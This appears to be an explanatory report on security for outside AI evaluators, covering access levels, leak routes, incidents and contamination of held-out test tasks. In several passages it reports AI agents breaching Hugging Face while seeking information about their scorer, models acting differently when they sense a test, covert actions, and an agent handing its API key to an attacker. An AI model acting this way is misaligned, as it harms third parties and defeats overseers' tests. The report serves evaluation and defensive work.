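# Security requirements for AI evaluators, and how shared facilities can help small evaluators meet them

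## What evaluators do and which secrets they hold

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests another company's AI model or reviews that company's safety practices. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems and are usually large language models. Developers, the companies that train these models, run their own tests before release. They also give evaluators access, because outsiders may catch problems the developers missed and because the public has little reason to trust a company's claims about its own product.

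Evaluators' work gives them access and information that other people want. A developer may let them use an unreleased model or tell them how it trained one. Evaluators also write test tasks, which lose their value once a model has been trained on them, and learn about incidents, cases in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. Developers therefore want proof that an evaluator can keep secrets before they share any. Providing that proof is hard for a small organisation, and one possible solution is for several evaluators to share a secured facility.

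### Who the evaluators are

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a new field of specialists. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how much substantial general-purpose work an AI system can do. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on auditing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also mentions Transluce, a research nonprofit, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology.

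Governments also evaluate models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists automated question sets that another model marks, tasks in which an AI agent must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer, sessions in which experts probe the model by hand, and studies that compare people working with and without the model. The automated tests take a few days and the human studies take several weeks. Some evaluators also read a developer's internal documents and judge whether its safety claims are sound.

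### Weights and the three access levels

A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Evaluators seldom need a copy, but many tests require more access than the public gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much background information they receive and how much time they have.

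AL1 is black-box access, which means the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs. It also includes the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), the option to switch off safety filters, and a "helpful-only" version of the model that was not trained to refuse. Evaluators need this level to test, for example, whether a model could troubleshoot a dangerous laboratory procedure. If the public version declines, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. Testing the helpful-only version removes most of that doubt.

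AL2, grey-box access, adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, and log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of one). These help in measuring rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of meeting it at all. With log-probabilities the evaluator can supply the answer and add up the terms:

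log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

A single pass then gives the probability, but only for the wording the evaluator tried. A hostile evaluator could also use these probabilities to work out the model's size and details of its architecture.

AL3, white-box access, lets the evaluator read and change what happens inside the model, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (which show how a small internal change would alter the output). A latent-space attack needs this level because the evaluator slightly changes the activations themselves, then watches for dangerous behaviour that no prompt had brought out.

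Definitions of white-box access differ in a way that matters a great deal for security. Hurel and colleagues include access to the weights themselves. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can do much of this work through an interface, or on the developer's premises, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator who works this way holds far less that a thief could steal.

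Practice lagged well behind the scheme when Charnock and colleagues published it in January 2026. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. All of the scheme's three levels assume at least 20 business days of testing. Later that year, according to NPR, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five for OpenAI's Astra model, and SecureBio received four.

### One engagement, from contract to report

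METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. Published accounts of this and similar engagements show how they usually proceed, and secrets are shared at almost every stage.

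UK AISI staff start preparing before the developer sends anything. They design the tasks, decide how to score them and outline the report, and they get all of this approved before they connect to the model. At this stage, the only secrets the evaluator holds are its own held-out tasks.

Next the two sides agree on a non-disclosure agreement, the scope, the dates, and rules on publication. At this stage, before getting any technical access, the evaluator learns the developer's first secret, which is that an unreleased model exists and roughly when it will be ready. METR (2026) describes giving each such model an animal codename and using it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it means. Its staff also avoid confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a listener who collects enough denials can work out what it does have access to.

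The developer then issues credentials, typically an API key, which is a string of characters that a program presents to use the model. The weights stay where they were, but a key to a model without safeguards is still dangerous because anyone who holds it can use the model. In the 2026 pilot, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

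Evaluators can also learn trade secrets from documents and conversations, without any access to the model. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

Once testing begins, the evaluator also exposes secrets to the developer. Every task it runs on a hosted model reaches the developer's servers as a prompt, which the developer could keep. UK AISI therefore asks for non-logging guarantees, more commonly called zero data retention. Meanwhile, the evaluator accumulates the model's answers. At METR, only the researchers on that evaluation can generate or read them.

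Evaluators discover some secrets during the test itself. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. Until the developer fixes such flaws, an attacker who obtained the evaluator's notes could use them as instructions.

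The evaluator's last step is the report. The developer may ask for redactions, though how much it can have removed is disputed. METR stated at the start of its pilot report that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. After publication, the evaluator still has transcripts and interview notes, and its keys may still work if nobody has revoked them.

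### Three classes of secret

In a post about two security incidents of its own, METR (2026) ranks the information it holds by sensitivity, from published results up to developers' training details, release dates and internal incidents. Grouping the information by owner makes it easier to see who would be harmed by a leak.

| Class of secret | Who owns it | Who would want it | What a leak costs | Can anyone undo the loss? |
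|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its trade secrets: weights, keys to unreleased or unfiltered versions, architecture, training methods | The developer | Rival companies, states, criminals who want a strong model without safeguards | Control over who runs the model; a commercial lead | Keys: the developer can revoke them, but not the use already made of them. Weights and methods: no |
| Held-out tasks and their answers | The evaluator, or whoever wrote the tasks for it | A developer that wants a better score; in biology or hacking, people after the hazardous content | The task's worth as a measurement, and trust in scores that relied on it | Not for the leaked task. The evaluator can write new ones, at a price, and loses comparability with older results |
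| Incident data: logs, transcripts, unrepaired flaws, victims' details | The developer, the victims, and the evaluator for what it found itself | Attackers, competitors, litigants, the press | Attacks through open flaws, victims' privacy, companies' willingness to report | In part. A repair makes a known flaw harmless, but nobody can recall personal details |

Weights would be the worst loss in the table, but few evaluators ever hold them. Day to day, evaluators hold keys, transcripts and knowledge in their employees' heads. Incentives also differ by class of secret. When an evaluator loses a developer's secret, most of the damage falls on others, so developers have good reason to impose controls. For held-out tasks, the evaluator has to ask the developer for promises, usually from the weaker bargaining position.

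### Theft, accident and misbehaviour by the model

METR's two incidents show how an insider's mistake can enable an outsider's theft. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had built the server's web application largely with AI help, and a fault in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key and got it. The key gave access only to public models, but over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use so many credits.

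In the second case, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer in May. Some outputs of sensitive models had ended up in it by mistake. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. Hackers were probing METR's systems in the same weeks, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. METR believes they never found the bug.

Insiders can also steal. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to mount a cyberattack, though they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely overall.

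A model can misbehave even when every employee is honest and careful. Evaluators run agents that write code and use networks, and these agents may break into other systems or send data out while pursuing their tasks. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of August, METR reported that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no agents hacking third parties. Background checks and non-disclosure agreements don't prevent this kind of failure, so evaluators have to run the model in an environment that contains it.

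### Why demand rose in autumn 2026

The Hugging Face breach also changed what people wanted from evaluators. Outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the breach, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the gravest risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

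On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) followed on 18 September, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices, so companies that had made no promise of their own now needed one too.

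Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, with company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work. METR's access is the deepest of three planned tiers. SecureBio is in the first tier, which is for narrowly scoped reviews.

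OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models. This looks like the white-box work that, as of January, Charnock and colleagues had not seen anyone try on a closed model, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The fourth assessor, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

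By late November critics were saying that OpenAI's program was less than Altman had promised, and their criticism is reasonable given its published terms. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

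Security is part of the justification for such limits. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security risk, protection of intellectual property or technical infeasibility. These grounds are so broad that it is hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI is being cautious or is simply reluctant to share. An evaluator that could demonstrate good security would at least weaken the security justification.

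## How a model or its trade secrets can leak through an evaluator

A developer that refuses an evaluator's request on security grounds seldom explains what it expects to go wrong. Hurel and colleagues tried to list what could go wrong by consulting 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of frontier developers, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and individual consultations. Their study covers only closed models and outside evaluators, not regulators.

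The study sorts the dangers into seven categories. Model theft is obtaining a working copy of the model. Capability reconstruction is learning enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one. Model manipulation alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A jailbreak or safety bypass gets around the model's restrictions without altering the model. Accidental exposure happens without an attacker. Credential compromise is the theft of a login or key, and access persistence is access that continues after the authorised period has ended. The study adds an eighth heading, weaponisation, for the harm an attacker might then do.

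Manipulation and jailbreaks mostly let people misuse a model without revealing how it works. The routes below come from the other categories, plus one the study barely covers, what evaluators' staff remember.

### Copying the weights

An exact copy requires the weight files. An evaluator can leak these only if it holds them or can reach the servers that do.

In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved external researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues say the researchers were working on safety and security, which makes this the closest case in their collection to evaluators leaking weights. It is a poor guide to how most evaluators work today, though, because Meta had sent out the model itself. Researchers who used it through an interface would have had no file to post.

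The size of the weights gives developers some protection. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend isolating the network on which a remote evaluation runs and throttling its bandwidth, which makes a large theft slower and easier to notice. Take a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each:

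10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

An intruder with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could therefore copy the whole model in an afternoon. If the developer limits egress (the data leaving the secured environment) to 1 GB a day, the same copy would take 1,000 days, and the model will probably be obsolete by then. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would shorten this to 500 days but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

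The cap works only because weights are big. A written training recipe fits in a megabyte, as do 500 test tasks of 2,000 characters each, and either would use a thousandth of one day's allowance. The cap therefore nearly rules out stealing weights over the network but does almost nothing to protect the secrets that evaluators more often hold. Somebody has to read what leaves to protect those. The cap also doesn't count a disk that an employee carries out of the building.

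### Training an imitation on the model's answers

A rival can get much of a model's value without its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model a very large number of prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this by abusing OpenAI's API. The claim did not involve an evaluator.

Egress caps are a poor defence against distillation too. English text is roughly four bytes per token, so a cap of 1 GB a day still allows about 250 million tokens of answers. A developer has to limit the number of queries instead, or look for prompts that seem designed to collect training data.

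Once a model is on sale, any customer can try to distill it, so an evaluator's account adds little risk. But before release, an evaluator may be one of very few outsiders able to query the model. It may also receive raw chains of thought and log-probabilities, which are more useful per answer for training a copycat model than the final text is.

Log-probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but because each set of scores comes from only *h* numbers, the sets can vary in only about *h* independent ways, however many prompts an evaluator sends. Somebody who collects more than *h* complete sets can count those ways with standard linear algebra and so learn *h*, the width of the model. Charnock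 and colleagues list *h* among the details that an evaluator with grey-box access might recover. Hurel and colleagues cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and others stole part of a commercial language model. What they took is far from a working copy, but a competitor would still like to know how large a model is and how its developer laid it out.

### Learning the training recipe

Besides their models, developers guard their methods, including how they select and clean data, the order in which they train, and how they teach a model to behave. AL3 access includes full documentation, so an evaluator may receive much of this in writing.

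Hurel and colleagues give the real case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors indicted in 2025 for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The prosecutors alleged that he took information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. The case did not involve evaluation, but it bears on embedded evaluators because the more closely their access resembles an employee's, the more of the same material they could take. Hurel and colleagues found too little detail to say whether the alleged theft helped anyone replicate a model.

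A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips and engineers to apply it. Hurel and colleagues include criminal groups among the likely thieves, but rival developers and states have far more to gain. Stolen weights are useful to more people, since a buyer can run them without knowing how to train a model. But weights lose value as newer models appear, while a rival can apply a good training method to every model it trains afterwards.

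### Stolen credentials and access left open

Most outsiders who want a model will find it easier to steal a login than to attack the developer's servers. Tlaie and Farrell rate threats to remote evaluations on two scales from 1 to 5. One measures the attacker's capacity, from hobbyists to the best-funded state programmes, and the other measures how far the threat depends on somebody intending harm. State espionage using previously unknown software flaws scores 5 on both, and an API key posted publicly by mistake scores 1 on both. A phishing email that tricks an evaluator into revealing a password scores 2 for capacity and 4 for intent. A misconfigured test environment that leaks one team's data to another scores 2 on both. The scores are their own estimates, but they show that some of the worst outcomes need very little skill. METR learned this when an attacker asked one of its agents for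 an API key.

Attackers also steal credentials in bulk from suppliers. In August 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that intruders had stolen access tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, and used them to extract large volumes of data from Salesforce customers. No evaluator was named, but evaluators also use outside software, and anyone who steals a supplier's token gets the same access the token gave the supplier.

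The 2026 case closest to evaluation involved Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic had restricted it to about 40 companies, but Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a few members of a private Discord chat had been using it since the day it was announced. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and guessed the model's location. They based the guess on what an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed about Anthropic's past practice.

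The link to evaluation rests on one anonymous source. According to Futurism, the source claimed to have permission to use technology for evaluating Anthropic's models, through another company that did contract work for Anthropic. Access meant for evaluation may therefore have been the way in. The accounts describe the company only as a contractor or vendor, not as an independent evaluator like METR or Apollo Research.

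Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told AFP the company was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic did not confirm the breach at the time. The source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that nothing so far indicated access had spread beyond the contractor's environment. The group reportedly built simple websites and avoided cyberattacks.

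If the reports are right, the contractor's login gave access to more than the contractor's work required. A login restricted to one named model would not have let the group reach another, however well it guessed. The number of people with access also mattered. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. By the same reasoning, a team of six evaluators adds little to the risk of leaking a model that many partners already use, but it adds more if the team is the only outside group with access to a version without safeguards.

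Access can also outlast a contract because nobody revokes it. If a key is left in an old script, it continues to work, and anyone who finds the script can use it. Hurel and colleagues point out that long-running access to prompts and answers lets someone extract information bit by bit, and that access to the servers is the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

The study's example looks more like accidental exposure than a case of this kind, because nobody's access had outlasted its purpose. Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to anyone, with guidance on which websites workers should use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. This happened in 2025, judging by the date of the article in the study's footnote, although the study's main text says July 2024. The contractor worked on training, not evaluation, and Business Insider found no evidence that anyone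 had misused the contents.

### What staff carry to a rival

Some evaluators work for several developers at once, as METR does for Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues warn that such evaluators could unintentionally pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how people learn on the job and seldom write down.

Suppose a researcher watches one company abandon a training method after months of trouble, and a competitor later mentions that it plans to try the same method. Without breaking any promise of confidentiality, the researcher may ask a question that shows the plan is a bad one. No file leaves a building, so egress limits don't stop the leak and logs don't record it. The competitor saves months of work, and the two companies may never realise why.

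Hurel and colleagues collect no cases of this kind, but that is weak reassurance because such a leak would be very hard to discover or prove. Developers can respond by telling evaluators less, as Anthropic does when it withholds its architecture from METR, or by restricting who may work for two developers, as some proposals would. But an evaluator who knows less about a model is more likely to miss something, and small evaluators may not have enough staff to form a separate team for each client.

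### How the RUSI study rates each kind of access

Hurel and colleagues rate the risks in a matrix, with kinds of access as rows and risk categories as columns. High means that the access is a primary means of carrying out the threat, which would be significantly harder without it. Medium means that the access helps meaningfully but is not the main means, and low means that its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash below marks a combination that the study does not rate.

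| Kind of access | Model theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistent access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, write | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
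| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Write access to the model's internals is rated the riskiest, with four high ratings, because anyone who has it can change how the model behaves. Computing infrastructure is the only kind of access with a rating in every column. Hurel and colleagues consider both evaluation data and prompts and outputs to have the lowest overall risk. Their ranking must rest on more than a count of the ratings, which would put configuration lowest because it is the only row without a high rating.

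The ratings are expert judgement, informed by published research and incidents. The study calls them "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. The summary mentions six types of access and the chapter on the matrix mentions seven, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

A combination marked with a dash in the matrix may still be risky. For example, the matrix gives no rating for stolen credentials in the row for tools and environment, but an earlier table in the same study lists API credentials as part of that kind of access and credential compromise as one of its risks. A developer who read only the matrix could overlook the ordinary risk of someone stealing an evaluator's API key.

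The ratings also don't measure how likely a threat is or how much damage it would do. Prompts rate high for safety bypass because people jailbreak models by prompting them. That rating doesn't measure how many evaluators would misuse a jailbreak, and it doesn't mean that one jailbreak would do as much harm as the loss of the weights. A developer can use the matrix to choose which threats to guard against in a given engagement, but not to show that an engagement is too risky to allow.

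Real incidents don't yet settle how likely such leaks are either. In the cases above, approved researchers received LLaMA before it leaked, and the Mythos reports mention a contractor with a claimed link to evaluation. The DeepSeek, Google, Salesloft and open-folder cases involved no evaluator. METR's two incidents did, but neither is known to have given an attacker access to an unreleased model. This record supports the view of Charnock and colleagues that leaks through evaluators are unlikely. But it covers a short period in which evaluators seldom had deep access, and companies disclose few incidents.

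### What deeper access is worth

Evaluators accept that deeper access increases the risk of a leak, but they argue that shallow tests are losing their value. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, bases this argument on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo's researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model while it worked. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can't run this experiment, because it requires changing the reasoning midway.

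Editing text gives an evaluator much less insight than white-box access. To show what white-box access adds, Apollo Research cites Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, but Anthropic found signs of this awareness in its activations in 6.5%. Someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness and found that some forms of misbehaviour increased.

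Anthropic obtained these results itself, so they show that the methods are useful but not that outsiders must use them. The argument for involving outsiders is that if only the developer can look inside the model, nobody else can check its claim that the model's good behaviour in tests was sincere. Apollo Research therefore asks that outside evaluators get access functionally equivalent to what the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Apollo Research sells this kind of testing and would benefit from such a rule, but Anthropic's results don't depend on that interest.

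Charnock and colleagues add that with deeper access, evaluators would miss fewer dangerous capabilities and be less likely to exaggerate the ones they find. They think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain the security risk. They also argue, less convincingly, that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks because companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. Companies have mostly volunteered for black-box tests, and their willingness to allow those is little evidence that they would gain from opening up the model's internals.

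The developers' concern is strongest when an evaluator wants the weight files themselves, but few evaluators do. Apollo Research wants raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, activations, and an interface for adjusting the model's internal signals. It could have all of these without a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

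The RUSI matrix doesn't show this difference, because it puts activations and weights together in its row for reading model internals. That row's high rating for theft mainly reflects the risk that someone copies the weights. Similarly, with write access, someone allowed to alter the production model could corrupt the model that customers use, but fine-tuning a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards can't. A developer who refuses all white-box work because of these ratings would rule out much work that is less risky than the ratings suggest.

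Activations also pose a practical problem because of their volume. If a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes per number, its activations take up 2 MB per token. Under an egress cap of 1 GB a day, an evaluator could export the activations for only 500 tokens, about a page of text. The same cap would hardly affect an evaluator who wanted only written answers. If a developer wants both a tight cap and serious white-box testing, the evaluator has to analyse the activations inside the secured environment and take out only the results.

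Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work for security reasons, but in 2025 they expected states to resist mandatory inspections by foreign entities and suggested voluntary visits in the meantime. METR's placement inside Anthropic is one such voluntary arrangement. An evaluator without an invitation needs to find a secured environment elsewhere, possibly one that relies on enclaves. Apollo Research expects sensitive tests to happen in "protected and isolated evaluation environments" and says that work on them has to start now, but it leaves the technical details to other researchers.

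## How test tasks leak and what a leak does to results

Evaluators must also keep some information from developers, especially their held-out tasks. If a task or its answer appears in a model's training data, or the model finds the answer during the test, the test is contaminated and the score is too high.

### From the writer to the score

Evaluators that need expert tasks often commission them from outside specialists, who keep drafts and answer keys on their own computers. A writer who pastes a draft into a public chatbot to check that it is hard enough has shown it to the chatbot's developer. A test can also be compromised if its source material is public. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genomics test built from published case reports. Even if nobody leaks the test, a model trained on the reports can recall which gene causes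 a disease without working it out.

The finished tasks then go into the evaluator's own storage. AISI gives access only to named staff who need it, and it regularly has its systems' defences tested with simulated attacks. Even without a leak, a result overstates the model's ability if staff adjust their prompts and tools on the same tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and testing.

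*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer receives each prompt in plain text once the test starts. The prompt may then end up in a debugging log, in abuse-monitoring records, or in a collection of user prompts that the company later trains on. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, and the evaluator can't see it.

After the test, evaluators may publish transcripts so that others can check their scoring. A transcript of a successful run contains the task and a working solution, and a company that gathers training text from the web may collect it. Evaluators also sometimes expose material by accident, as METR did with its transcript viewer.

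Some models find the answers during the test. An agent with web search may find a published copy of the task. An agent without web search may find the answer in the test environment, for example when a coding task is taken from a real software project and the files still include the project's later fixes. Agents may also attack outside systems, as in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when they sought information about the scorer.

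Web search can also leak a task, since an agent may type the task into a search engine. For this reason, *ARC Prize Verified*, the testing policy of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, rules out web search by default. Benchmark authors can't promise that no model will look up the answers, because that depends on which tools each evaluator allows and how the model uses them, so someone has to read the transcripts of each run to check.

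### What leaked tasks do to a score

If *c* is the share of tasks that leaked, then:

observed score = (1 − c) × true score + c × score on leaked tasks

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model would solve 30% of them honestly. Twenty tasks have leaked, and the model solves 95% of those:

observed score = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95% = 24% + 19% = 43%

The leak has added 13 points, enough to put this model ahead of an uncontaminated rival that scores 40%. The same leak would add only 5 points to a model with a true score of 70%, because that model would have solved most of the leaked tasks anyway. Contamination therefore raises the scores of weak models more, provided that all models memorise equally well.

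In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated models to measure how leaked test tasks affect scores. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

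The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. Contaminated models did no better than clean ones on problems with new wording or different numbers. They also reproduced the memorised solutions less reliably when they chose words more randomly. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

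Schaeffer and colleagues caution that their thresholds may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger, and they tested only one benchmark. The dose matters as well. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model read 20 tokens per parameter, so for the largest model 100 copies came to:

100 × 1.4 million ÷ (20 × 344 million) ≈ 2% of its training text

A few hundred tasks that leaked into trillions of tokens would make up a much smaller share of the training text. The experiments also showed that adding fresh text dilutes the effect, and that larger models lose their advantage more readily when this happens. But developers use much less text in the later stages of training, so tasks that leaked into those stages would carry more weight.

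Contamination was already common in older models. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, which found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only the first and largest stage of training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some models' scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed.

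Readers could correct an inflated score if they knew *c*, but publications rarely help them estimate it. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review benchmark papers, outside evaluators' reports and developers' reports on their own models. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 21% mentioned the problem of test items in the training data, and 5% fully explained what the testers had done about it. The two coders often disagreed, so these percentages are rough.

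A leaked safety test can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a model's danger. If the test measures a dangerous skill, the inflated score may cause a false alarm, or a developer may dismiss a real alarm as contamination. If it measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, a model that has trained on those exact requests will look safer than it is.

### Reserve sets, markers and new versions

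An evaluator can detect a leak by holding back a reserve set, tasks that it has never shown to any model. If the model in the example scored 43% on the main set and 30% on the reserve set, a leak would be one explanation. Luck would be another, especially with few tasks. For a clean model with a true score of 30%, a main set of 100 tasks and a reserve set of 50, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of:

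√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points

Evaluators usually want a gap of two standard errors before they rule out luck. Here that is 16 points, so they would probably miss the 13-point leak. With 200 reserve tasks the threshold falls to about 11 points, but a small evaluator would have to pay for 200 tasks it hardly ever uses.

Running a reserve set on a hosted model also sends the tasks to the developer, so the set is no longer held in reserve. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore divides its secret tasks into two sets. It sends the semi-private set to developers' APIs and acknowledges that some of it may leak over time. It shows the private set to only a few trusted parties and uses it for a prize competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls that set "theoretically free from leakage". Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) write in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective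 external evaluation* that OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set because of the risk of exposure. The best-protected tasks are therefore of little use for testing the closed models that people most want to know about.

The ARC Prize Foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. If the gap between them narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have been exposed. This method stops working when models get nearly everything right. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, so its public score could be at most 2.5 points higher, whether or not any tasks had leaked.

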